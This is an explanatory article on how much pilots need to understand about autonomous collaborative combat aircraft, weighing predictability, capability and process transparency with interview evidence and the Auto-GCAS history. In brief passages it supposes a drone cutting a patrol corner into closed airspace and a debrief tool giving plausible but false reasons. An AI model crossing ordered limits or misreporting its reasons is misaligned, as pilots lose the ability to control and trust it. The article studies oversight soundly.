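# How much military pilots need to know about the inner workings of autonomous aircraft

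## Autonomous wingmen and what a pilot can be told about them

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies missions alongside crewed fighters. A person assigns it a task instead of flying it by remote control, and onboard software works out how to do the task. The US Air Force intends to send CCAs on strike, reconnaissance and electronic jamming missions with its F-22s and F-35s, and later the F-47. The aim is to extend the reach of a limited number of crewed jets, help them survive longer and add more aircraft to the force.

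A pilot who flies with a human wingman knows a good deal about that person before take-off. The two have trained to the same standards, can talk by radio, and can work out together after landing why a plan failed. When the wingman is a machine, somebody has to decide what the pilot is told about it, and pilots and researchers disagree on what that should be. Some ask only that the machine reliably behaves the same way in the same situation, some want enough insight to judge what it can do, and some argue that if a machine is called a teammate, the pilot must be able to see part of its reasoning.

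### What the pilot commands and what the software decides

An F-22 pilot took tactical control of a CCA in flight during an October 2026 test, as Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent the CCA broad directives instead of steering it, and its onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time.

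Weapons are a partial exception. When a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in 2026, the U.S. Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's largest weapons programmes, added that the aircraft can run the firing sequence autonomously within parameters that the pilot defines.

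Search (2026) was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, he expects that the decision-making software, which he calls an agent, could one day control the aircraft from engine start until the return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

Two layers of software carry out the pilot's orders, as Col. Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of buying fighters, described in early 2026 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying and safe, and is closely tied to the particular airframe. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out the task and directs the flight autonomy through a standard interface. The government owns the specification for that interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The U.S. Air Force published it as a technical standard in July 2026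 (*Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*).

This split affects what a pilot can learn about the aircraft, because the Air Force can replace the mission software without changing anything else. In February 2026 Helfrich disclosed that a YFQ-44A had switched in flight from one package, Shield AI's Hivemind, to another, Anduril's Lattice. Anduril reported that Lattice flew the same test points. But Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for CCAs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the packages are neither the same nor fully equal. A pilot who is used to how one package behaves may know rather little about an identical-looking jet that runs the other, or about the same jet after an update.

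### The American programme at the end of 2026

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both competing aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, into production. The production versions drop the Y, which marks a prototype. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the first increment will be at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The price is secret, but Helfrich said it meets the goal of a third of an F-35's, or less than about $30 million each. A YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after take-off in California that April. General Atomics' aircraft stayed on the ground for about six weeks and resumed test flights in May with a software fix.

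The competition to supply mission software is still open. In February the U.S. Air Force reported in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that it had paired Collins Aerospace, whose package is called Sidekick, with the YFQ-42, and Shield AI with the YFQ-44. In June it set up a pool of six vendors and funded three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for a first six-month round. It plans to choose a primary supplier in summer 2027, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of operators in the field, so their opinions affect how much a vendor is paid.

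Those opinions come largely from Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. It works out how ordinary units should use CCAs, and the Air Force gave it prototypes well before the design was final. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Jensen stressed that the unit's own members, not test pilots or engineers, ran every YFQ-44A sortie during an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He compares the software to a student pilot who must first show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft.

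On 3 December 2026 two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for the programme's own aircraft. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) gives the current target as at least 500 CCAs by 2032. It also quotes Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, who said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live integration of CCAs into a combined push by older and newer fighters. He expected trust to come from small steps of that kind. Until that month no American pilot had flown with these aircraft in a large formation, so earlier claims about what pilots will need from them rested on simulators, small tests and experience with other machines.

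### Why a learned policy is harder to read than rules

Aircraft have flown themselves in a limited sense since the first autopilots of the 1910s. Engineers wrote those systems as rules. A patrol rule, for example, might make the aircraft turn to follow a boundary when it is less than five miles ahead. Anyone can read that line of code to find out why the aircraft turned and what it will do next time.

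This works as long as the people who write the rules can foresee the situations. In a 2024 interview in Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, used driving as an example. Cruise control holds 30 mph until the driver tells it to stop, but it is much harder to write rules for driving through central New York among jaywalkers and stray bicycles. He thinks the environments that military aviation faces are more like New York.

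Machine learning replaces the written rules with a learned policy, a decision rule that comes out of training on data or in simulation. One can write it as

a = π_θ(o)

where o is everything the software takes in at a given moment (position, speed, sensor readings, the boundary, the pilot's last order), a is the action it puts out, and θ is a long list of numbers. Engineers choose an objective and a training environment. The training procedure then adjusts θ again and again so that the actions score better. Col. Tucker Hamilton, at the time the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described this in Eddins's *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development* as a mathematical loop in which the software rewrites parts of itself to optimise an objective that humans have defined. No engineer writes "turn here". If the aircraft turns, the cause lies spread across θ, and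 a person who opens the file finds only numbers. Valpiani told Eddins that people find the resulting patterns hard to read and understand, and hard to predict once the software leaves the laboratory.

He went further with Prince, saying that a learned system asked to do the same thing twice may produce two completely different outcomes. A policy with a fixed θ usually returns the same a for exactly the same o, unless its designers have built in a random draw. But the pilot's order is only a small part of o. Wind, heading, distance to the boundary and sensor noise all differ from one pass to the next, and a small difference can change the output from a left turn to a right one. Search makes a compatible point, that behaviour which looks random is the output of a trained model working on the data it receives, so testers can measure its tendencies. The difficulty for the pilot is that two situations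 which look the same from the cockpit may be different inputs to the model.

Valpiani's experience comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Test Pilot School flies from Edwards. Its computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a Cessna to a 747. The school, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA turned it into what he calls an "autonomy sandbox" for immature software. A pilot and an engineer oversee the software from the cockpit and can intervene, and the system's built-in boundaries protect them from code that performs badly. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used the aircraft for one-on-one dogfights flown by machine-learning software. The software was always given the other aircraft's position, which no fighter in combat can count on. The Air Force planned later work in which the software would have to find its opponent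 with radar and other sensors.

How far this applies to Sidekick, Hivemind and Lattice depends on how much of each package is learned, which the Air Force did not state when it announced the contracts. A package could well use a learned policy for some tasks and written rules for others. Search, who has supervised such software in flight, describes it as a trained model that may not follow a pre-coded script.

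### A patrol with one corner missing

Search describes the first live flight of the autonomy core in one of these aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a marked area, which meant working out which way to turn to stay inside. He thinks this task is easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, but the aircraft made an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible collision.

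He builds a hypothetical case from similar elements. A CCA on a routine combat patrol must stay within a geographic area, and one corner of that area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust easily, but the number of options grows sharply for the agent, and it may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the boundary.

Search does not say whether the short cut crosses the closed airspace or stays well inside the new boundary. Crossing the airspace would break the order, while staying inside the boundary may be a better patrol than the one the pilot had in mind. She may be unable to tell which is happening in the first seconds of the turn. With rule-based software, she could presume a fault, since such software has gone wrong if it departs from its rules. Search argues that this presumption fails for agents, whose behaviour can be both unexpected and correct, and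 he wants a manual that teaches operators to judge such surprises on their merits.

### Three kinds of knowledge

People in the programme do not always separate the different things a pilot might know about that turn. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said that the Air Force must deploy the software in a way that lets him "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs". Air & Space Forces Magazine took this to mean a need to understand why the AI pilot made its decision, which is a different demand. Most drivers can predict what an automatic gearbox will do without knowing what determines when it changes gear.

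Input-output predictability means the pilot can foresee what the system will do in a given situation without knowing how it decides. On the patrol, she would know that when a corner closes, this aircraft will turn early and cut across.

Capability transparency is information about what the system can and cannot do, under which conditions and how reliably. It might tell her that the software stays inside rectangular areas very dependably but has a weaker record in irregular ones, which is what this area has just become. (The record is invented, but Search does suggest that an unfamiliar shape of airspace may trouble an agent more than a change of mission would.)

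Process transparency is information about how the system reached a decision, including its goal, the evidence it used and the options it weighed. Here the pilot would learn that the aircraft's goal is to cover as much ground as possible, that it has registered the closure, and that it ranked the shortcut above the route along the edge.

A pilot can know what an aircraft will do, how reliable it is, or how it reaches its decisions without knowing the other two. Repetition alone may teach a pilot what the aircraft will do, and testers can compile a record of reliability without looking inside the software. Process transparency is harder to provide, because someone has to find out what happened between input and output and put it into words or symbols.

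IEEE P7001, a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that became IEEE 7001-2021, defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the stakeholder. Because designers count as a source, a briefing before take-off can qualify as well as a cockpit display. Even a complete printout of θ would not qualify, since no pilot could use it. Process transparency clearly fits the definition. Capability transparency fits when it concerns causes, such as the fact that training included few irregular areas, but a bare success rate is a borderline case. Predictability is something the pilot has or lacks rather than a transfer of information, and transparency is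 one way to get it.

An explanation gives a person reasons for a behaviour, and those reasons may not match what caused it. Jensen would like to ask a large language model after each flight what the autonomy did at a certain time and place, and why, much as crews question one another when they reconstruct a flight in a debrief. Developers are still working on such a tool. If it worked from the flight log and a general knowledge of patrols, it might report, plausibly, that the aircraft cut the corner to save fuel, even though fuel played no part in the policy's choice. The pilot would then have an explanation but not transparency in the IEEE's sense.

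Calibrated trust, by contrast, describes how the pilot uses the aircraft, whatever she has been told about it. Her trust is calibrated when her reliance matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. She relies on the software too little if she overrides the short cut when it is harmless, and too much if she allows it when it leads into closed airspace. A pilot could learn to rely on the software the right amount over hundreds of flights without seeing how it works, and even a full account of its reasoning would not guarantee that she did.

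## What pilots have said in interviews and surveys

Few pilots have flown with a CCA so far, so most of what pilots have said about their needs concerns a machine they had to imagine. Researchers have interviewed or surveyed Air Force pilots, test pilots, senior officers and cadets, usually about trust in general. Which of the three kinds of knowledge people ask for seems to depend more on the moment they have in mind than on the person. After a lapse or a surprise, they want reasons. Before they rely on the machine, they want to know how good it is, and in flight they mostly want to know what it is doing, without extra work.

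### After the machine has done something wrong

The most direct evidence from American pilots comes from *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held 14 semi-structured interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics, using prepared questions but with room to follow up on whatever the pilots raised. They then did a thematic analysis, grouping ideas that recurred across the answers.

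The pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, so they might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they felt that it had matured, they probably would. If a CCA marked a civilian lorry as a target in its first month with the squadron, for example, the pilot might blame herself for sending it somewhere too crowded. After two years of good flights, she would be more likely to blame the machine.

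To trust the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation (process transparency). They would also expect some sign that it was improving or planned to improve. But they doubted that they could understand a machine's processing at all. Lopez and colleagues describe a duality in which the machine is both a childlike teammate that cannot bear moral responsibility and an advanced system that may be too complex to understand.

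This is good evidence that pilots want to see how the machine reasons, but only in the fairly narrow case where it has broken their trust by acting unethically. An aircraft that cuts the corner of its patrol area has probably not done anything unethical, and the pilot may only want to know whether to stop it. Pilots can also wait until everyone has landed to understand a past lapse, so the evidence is of rather little use to a cockpit designer.

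A human wingman who has made a mistake can offer the expected sign of improvement by promising to practise, but software with a fixed policy improves only when its developer updates it. The pilot would then be getting to know a partly unfamiliar machine just when she wants reassurance about the old one.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* describes focus groups with people who had just done a team task with a simulated autonomous teammate. The teammate committed ethical violations and then either apologised or denied them. Participants trusted it less after the violations, and neither response restored their trust, although they thought they could still trust it to perform tasks. This does not contradict what pilots said in the interviews, because an apology does not explain how the machine reached its decision. The finding suggests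 that people can separate a machine's ethics from its competence, and might keep using an autonomous wingman whose conduct they disapprove of.

The parental attitude also leaves open who is accountable. Search, the CCA pilot, argues in War on the Rocks that the Air Force must define operators' responsibility for a system's behaviour as conditions change. Otherwise, he thinks, operators will have no reason to trust these systems or take responsibility for what the systems do. The pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed expected to feel responsible anyway, at least for an immature machine. But feeling responsible is different from accepting formal blame for a decision the pilot did not make and may not be able to reconstruct.

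### When the machine surprises the pilot

Pilots can want to know a machine's reasons even when it has done nothing wrong. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four pilots for about an hour and a half each. Three were test pilots with a fighter background, two of whom also regularly tested passenger aircraft, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. They averaged 9,230 flying hours. The interviews were about AI that assists a crew inside the cockpit, so the pilots had in mind a machine that mostly gave advice.

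One pilot wanted to know why the system proposed a course of action when he had seen the situation differently. Knowing the reason, he could either accept that the machine was right or overrule it. Zhang and colleagues' resulting design guideline is to provide explanations when the output differs from what the pilot expects. They cite similar findings that medical professionals look for explanations particularly when an AI's suggestion surprises them.

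This would keep the amount of information down. On the patrol with the missing corner, the pilot would get a reason only when the aircraft turned early instead of following the boundary. But the software would need to infer what she expected, and the pilots in these interviews complained that existing systems fail to recognize their intentions. It may be simpler to let the pilot ask. She can hear the reason for a suggestion before acting on it, but she can ask about a wingman's turn only after it has begun.

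Similar wishes came up in a survey by McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), reported in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*. The researchers, who work for the firm Sonalysts, wanted advice on building a simulated environment for research on teams of humans and AI. They invited 13 colleagues with military backgrounds and command and control experience, and 12 completed the survey. This was not a sample of pilots. Some answers refer to Navy service, and the scenario involved a command staff using data from all the services.

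When respondents were asked what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate, the most common answer, given by three of them, was understanding its decision logic. Two wanted transparency about data, one wanted to know how developers had trained the system, and one wanted the system to be able to explain its conclusions. Another would distrust a system that recommended something nobody on the team had considered, especially if it gave no justification.

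One of the three respondents who asked for decision logic said that understanding the "logic tree" would build trust, and that behaviour contradicting this understanding would break it. That request makes sense for rule-based software, but a learned policy may have no such tree. A simplified tree could reproduce most of the policy's behaviour, but the aircraft would sometimes depart from it, and this respondent would take each departure as a reason for distrust. A simplified explanation could therefore do harm if pilots mistake it for the real mechanism.

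Another respondent wanted the simulated environment to include behaviour that is unexpected but correct. This is much closer to Search's view of surprises.

### How good the machine is

Another pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues compared working with an AI to working with a junior colleague. A captain can talk to a young co-pilot and set expectations before they fly, but the pilot did not see how to do that with an AI. He asked, "How does it tell how good it is?" He was asking for capability transparency. Giving reasons for each decision would not provide this, because even a new co-pilot who explains every decision fluently may be bad at landing in a crosswind.

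The Sonalysts respondents suggested two sources for this knowledge. Two wanted a history of good performance, which a pilot can study before take-off. Two wanted the system to signal when a problem was "out of bounds", meaning beyond what it could handle, and one of them also cared about how smoothly a human could then take over. In a separate set of questions, the respondents gave an average rating of 4.25 on a five-point scale to a teammate that watches for conditions in which it is likely to fail and warns people not to rely on it.

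A warning in flight is more useful than a general record because it concerns the current situation. It is also harder to get right, because the software has to detect its own problems, and some of the worst failures are likely to be ones it does not detect. A pilot who had learned to expect a warning might take the absence of one to mean that all was well.

Lt. Col. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College tested how stated performance affects trust, and described the results for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Navy war colleges. Each read nine scenarios about a hypothetical war in which US forces used a new AI-enhanced technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes, covering how the military used the technology, with what results and under what oversight. After each scenario, the officers rated their trust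 in working with the technology from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). Lushenko could then compare the average rating for scenarios with a given feature, such as high precision, to the average for those without it.

Officers trusted the technology more when it was non-lethal, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. They also cared about civilian casualties, protection of friendly forces, its contribution to the mission and compliance with international law. One officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. In November, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

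The officers responded to information about performance, which supports giving such information to the machines' users. But the scenarios presented precision as a fact, while a real squadron would have to decide how far a figure from test flights applies to a particular mission. Lushenko also names no attribute for whether the machine could explain itself, so his results cannot show whether officers would give up some precision for an explanation, or the reverse.

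### What it is doing now, and how much work it makes

The pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues talked much less about trust than about whether AI could cope with complicated and changing situations and how much it would burden them when it could not. Human factors researchers call this problem clumsy automation, which reduces the workload when the pilot has little to do and adds to it when the pilot is busy. One pilot feared having to deal with alerts prepared for a mission that had since changed. Another had tried a prototype assistant that did not plan ahead, and said he would throw such a co-pilot off his flight deck.

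In the same interviews, one pilot described a display that takes almost no effort to read. It marks the normal range of hydraulic pressure in green, so he does not care whether the value is 260 or 280 bar as long as the needle is in the green. He knows what to expect and can compare it with what he sees, without modelling the hydraulic system in his head. Zhang and colleagues warn that a complex black-box model could leave pilots unable to predict what the system will do or understand what it shows them. They argue that explanations mostly help with understanding the output. To form expectations about what the system will do next, pilots probably need to be actively involved in the work, because people who process information passively have lower situation awareness.

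That is an argument for predictability, though the researchers also recommend explanations. The same approach for a CCA might give the pilot something like a green band, perhaps a region on the map where the aircraft should stay for the next minute. She would not have to know how it chose its route. But someone would have to work out the band for a learned policy, and it would need to be narrow enough to be useful.

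Fighter pilots made related demands in interviews reported in *The Next Generation Cockpit* (Weigand and Embacher, 2024). The interviews covered uncrewed platforms and adaptive automation, which changes its behaviour or the cockpit display as the situation changes. The pilots agreed that they needed to see what adaptive automation was doing to trust it and keep their situation awareness. They also discussed the reasons for a change and whether they could predict it. One would be happy for the aircraft to tell him that it had changed state, but not if it kept switching wildly between states. All of them wanted to be able to override the automation.

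The pilots agreed less about uncrewed aircraft. They wanted to manage the aircraft rather than steer every small movement, and to keep critical decisions for themselves. Some feedback from the aircraft was always necessary, but the pilots were almost evenly split on communication, and several thought it should depend on the situation. Weigand and Embacher declined to derive a firm requirement from these views. One pilot warned against adding work for the only person in the cockpit, who should be making decisions rather than constant small adjustments.

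Much of this concerns the aircraft's current state, such as which task it is on, whether it has received an order and whether something has just changed. This information does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of knowledge, because a pilot may know that the aircraft is in its patrol mode without being able to predict its next turn, judge its reliability or follow its reasoning. The Sonalysts respondents gave notifying teammates of progress and changes of state 4.67 out of 5, the highest score among the agent features that McCarthy and colleagues list as having the most agreement. Accepting new guidance as priorities change came next at 4.50. Respondents could rate only the features that the researchers had thought to include, but the ratings suggest that some of what people call transparency is ordinary status reporting.

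### Officers who speak about the actual programme

Officers working on CCAs have mostly talked about them in human terms. Jensen told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his Experimental Operations Unit sees the software as essentially "the pilot in the seat". This view, together with his comparison to a student pilot, is similar to the parental role that Lopez and colleagues found. In both cases a person supervises a learner and gives it more freedom as it proves itself.

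The War Zone's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* quotes a Navy instructor named Jbeily, who in one answer called for consistent behaviour, insight into that behaviour, and a thorough debrief on why his partner acted as they did. He addressed this imagined partner as "you", as he would a fellow pilot, and then asked how to build the same trust in any platform. Taken literally, he wants both predictability and process transparency, with the questions about reasons coming after the flight.

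Comparing AI to a human may lead pilots to expect more than it can deliver. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their pilots spoke of AI as a single intelligent being, often a co-pilot, and then criticised it for lacking a co-pilot's judgement. One Sonalysts respondent thought that an autonomous teammate should act as much like a human as possible, but when the researchers suggested that humans and machines should be able to swap roles, the most common response was to disagree.

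These officers know the aircraft better than most people in the interview studies do, but they are speaking publicly about programmes they work on. The aircraft are also still changing. A speaker in the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* said that CCA was moving so fast that the Air Force had to develop tactics in parallel. Pilots may therefore need different things from the software that reaches their squadrons than they learned to ask of this year's version.

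### How much weight these answers can bear

Small interview studies are better at finding which views exist than at measuring how common they are. Suppose one pilot in ten holds a view and researchers pick 14 pilots at random. The chance that at least one of them holds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. So the interviews by Lopez and colleagues had a good chance of finding even fairly uncommon opinions, if the pilots voiced them. With four pilots, the chance falls to about 34%.

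Agreement among a few pilots is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues are confident that a larger sample would have given similar results, because all four pilots in their study worried mainly about operational complexity. But if only 70% of pilots shared that worry, four pilots chosen at random would all share it about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Researchers also rarely get to choose pilots at random. Lushenko's survey is much larger, but he describes the senior officers in it as a convenience sample that does not represent the Army or the Navy.

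Many respondents also had little experience with autonomous systems to base their answers on. When McCarthy and colleagues asked which ones they used, the answers included lane-departure warnings, Google Maps and Siri. Someone whose closest experience is with a phone assistant may sincerely say they want to understand an AI teammate's logic but never look at it in practice.

Trust also changes with experience. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust forms, lasts or declines as people work with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. It contrasts this approach with models that list the factors behind trust, which give a static picture. An interview held before anyone has flown with the machine also captures trust at only one point in time. The pilots in the study by Lopez and colleagues expected their own standards to shift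 as the machine matured.

The word "trust" also covers several things. *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls trust abstract, subjective and difficult to measure, and notes that much of the research concerns conventional automation. Some of the fighter pilots whom Weigand and Embacher interviewed said that trust does not matter, because their lives depend on their aircraft and they are forced to trust it. A high trust rating on a survey also does not mean that the trust matches the system's reliability. Lushenko's cadets may have trusted inaccurate systems too much, or they may have reasonably accepted some inaccuracy for the sake of the mission, and their ratings alone do not show which.

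Pilots may also misjudge what helps them. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was difficult to monitor automation, their interviewees reported no problems, and some seemed irritated by the question. The researchers advise caution about these answers, since many studies have found that people become complacent and rely too heavily on automated systems. A pilot who overestimates how well she monitors an autopilot could also misjudge how much an explanation would help her. To find out whether the information helps, researchers have to give it to some operators, withhold it from others and compare how well they perform.

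## The case for predictable inputs and outputs

On this view, a pilot needs to know what the aircraft will do and can leave the software's inner workings to engineers. Defenders can accept that knowing the reasons for the aircraft's behavior has some value, but they claim that a pilot can fly and fight well without that knowledge if the aircraft behaves consistently. They also claim that she already relies on many things without knowing how they work.

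### Relying on what one cannot inspect

A fighter pilot does not understand her radar as its designers do, and she cannot know exactly what the pilot flying next to her is thinking. A 2021 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes how naval aviators come to trust their aircraft and each other. Student aviators complete hundreds of hours of classes, simulators and flights, and the wings they earn certify that they have met a known standard. Trust in an aircraft comes from thousands of flying hours, built-in tests before each flight and the signature of the plane captain, who checks the jet on the ground.

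The article proposes to treat autonomous wingmen the same way. The Navy would certify software for a particular airframe and mission, much as it qualifies an F/A-18 pilot to fly that aircraft but not a P-8 patrol aircraft. Crews would then run checks before each flight and get used to the machine by flying with it. The MQ-25 tanker drone made headlines when it first refuelled a Super Hornet in 2021, but such refuellings will become routine with repetition.

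The comparisons to a radar and a human wingman are both incomplete. A pilot who trusts a radar also trusts engineers who can usually trace a fault to a component and work out when it will recur, which is much harder with a learned policy. She can also guess what a human wingman will do in a situation new to both of them, because they had the same training and would probably notice the same things. The article itself goes beyond consistency, calling for aviators to know which conditions may strain the software's decision-making and for transparency about how and why it decides.

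The argument from attention is independent of these comparisons. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes how, when software manoeuvres a crewed fighter, the pilot has to divide her attention between monitoring it and her other tasks. An explanation takes up some of that same attention and may not be worth the time. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomous systems warns that decision aids can make people slower to decide, often without making them as accurate as designers hoped.

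In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Col. Helfrich said that when pilots in the CCA programme first tried the tablet for directing a CCA, they kept asking to see more, as if they were flying the aircraft themselves. With practice they asked for less, and wanted a picture of the whole battle and a little information about the CCA. Experienced users now tell newcomers that they can ask for the rest but will not need it. Helfrich did not list what the pilots gave up. It may have been mostly flight data, in which case pilots who lost interest in that detail may still have wanted to know the reasons for the aircraft's actions.

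### Trust through flying together

Lt. Cmdr. Jbeily, the Navy instructor who called for consistent behaviour, thinks pilots have to fly with the drones before they can count on that consistency. He told The War Zone that Navy pilots already fire real missiles at drones on test ranges to get comfortable with the weapon before they need it. In combat, he said, people fall back on their basic level of training. He accepts that some of the training will be simulated, since a CCA may be dozens or hundreds of miles away and the pilot may never see it. But he thinks pilots need some live flight before they trust another aircraft to join their formation or use weapons.

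Jbeily only partly agrees with this position, since he also wants to hear reasons in a debrief, but his missile example supports it well. A pilot who has fired a missile on the range has learned roughly what it does after launch without needing an account of its guidance software.

Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for the aircraft to explain them to the pilot. In late 2025, test pilots at Edwards flew the X-62A in a project called Have Remy. When they received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, the onboard AI carried out an evasive manoeuvre without the pilot's control, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*. OJ Sanchez, who runs Lockheed's Skunk Works, said that the pilot did not have to do anything and that the aircraft's response was "tactically appropriate".

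If the software had first explained why it chose a left break over a right one, the missile would have come closer while the pilot listened. She needs to know beforehand that the aircraft will break hard when a warning comes, so that she can brace and does not fight the controls. But Have Remy is weak evidence that she can safely know only that. The missile was simulated, the account comes from the company that developed the system, and Defense One reported neither the number of runs nor a failure rate. Pilots also helped to train the AI models, so at least some of those pilots knew more about the software than a squadron pilot would.

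### What Cropsey meant by inputs and outputs

On the same panel where Helfrich told his story about the tablet, Lt. Gen. Cropsey said he wanted to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs". Air & Space Forces Magazine read this as a demand for reasons, but the rest of his answer mostly supports a more modest reading. He worried that if the Air Force makes the software too complex too quickly, people will lose their sense of whether an output fits the input. He wanted to "thin slice" the problem into narrow decisions, so that a person could look at a result and conclude they would have decided much the same.

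His example was a driver with a navigation app. The app recommends an odd route, the driver ignores it, and he gets stuck behind a wreck. After this has gone badly ten or fifteen times, he starts following the app. He has learned to rely on it from its results, without knowing how it calculates a route.

Cropsey also gave an example that supports the magazine's reading. Navigation apps now show alternative routes and how much longer each would take, and he said their makers did this because of trust. This provides a little process transparency, since the driver sees which options the app compared and on what measure. So Cropsey seems to want narrow tasks whose results a person can check, with a little information about the options where it helps. One limit of his test is that a person who approves only the decisions they would have made themselves will also reject some that are correct but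 unexpected.

Another speaker on the panel, Shannon Pallone, who buys command and control systems for the Space Force, described a case where results were not enough. Her team had to take automation out of a system because battle managers had to defend its recommendations to their superiors but did not understand why it made them. The team could put the automation back once they could list the factors behind a recommendation. A pilot whose CCA is dodging a missile does not have to justify the turn at that moment, but she may have to after landing, which would put her in much the same position as the battle managers.

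### The collision-avoidance system that pilots resisted

The best-documented test of the position is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 from its pilot. It is meant for cases where a working aircraft is about to hit the ground because the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 G) and hands control back. Development began in 1983 or earlier, and the Air Force brought the system into the fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, 2015). *Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of slides that the Air Force cleared for release, reports that pilots fiercely resisted the system despite its potential to save their lives.

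Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it can save them only if they accept it. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that pulled up during an attack run.

The engineers therefore had to find out how long the system could wait. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. These flights produced a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds, meaning that Auto-GCAS acts 1.5 seconds before even a full-strength recovery would be too late to clear the ground. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 375 metres in that time.

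For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about what made them trust the system. The main reason was that it did not interfere when they didn't need it. The second was its reliability, which they had seen for themselves in testing. The designers had aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record. The pilots also trusted the system because it used the recovery that pilots learn in training.

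In a study by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. They tended to trust it too little at first and still slightly too little by the time of the study. Most (64%) would accept a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, and those with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS were the most reluctant. This fits the claim that trust comes from repeated use. But the pilots rated their earlier trust from memory, and Koltai and colleagues warn that people who helped to develop the system may have been too positive about it.

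Reputation affected pilots' trust before they had flown with the system. Some had heard that it did not work, although none of the crashed aircraft had carried it, and others wrongly believed they had flown with it. Test pilots trusted the system more before their first flight because they respected the engineers, and they believed fellow pilots more readily than managers. So a squadron may well judge a CCA by what other pilots say long before the aircraft has a record of its own.

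Studies of ordinary F-16 pilots also support this view. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the study's first year, pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, informed their trust, and they blamed faults on hardware. To the researchers' surprise, pilots reported that activations had not hurt the system's reputation. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and their use of it. By November 2023, Auto-GCAS had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

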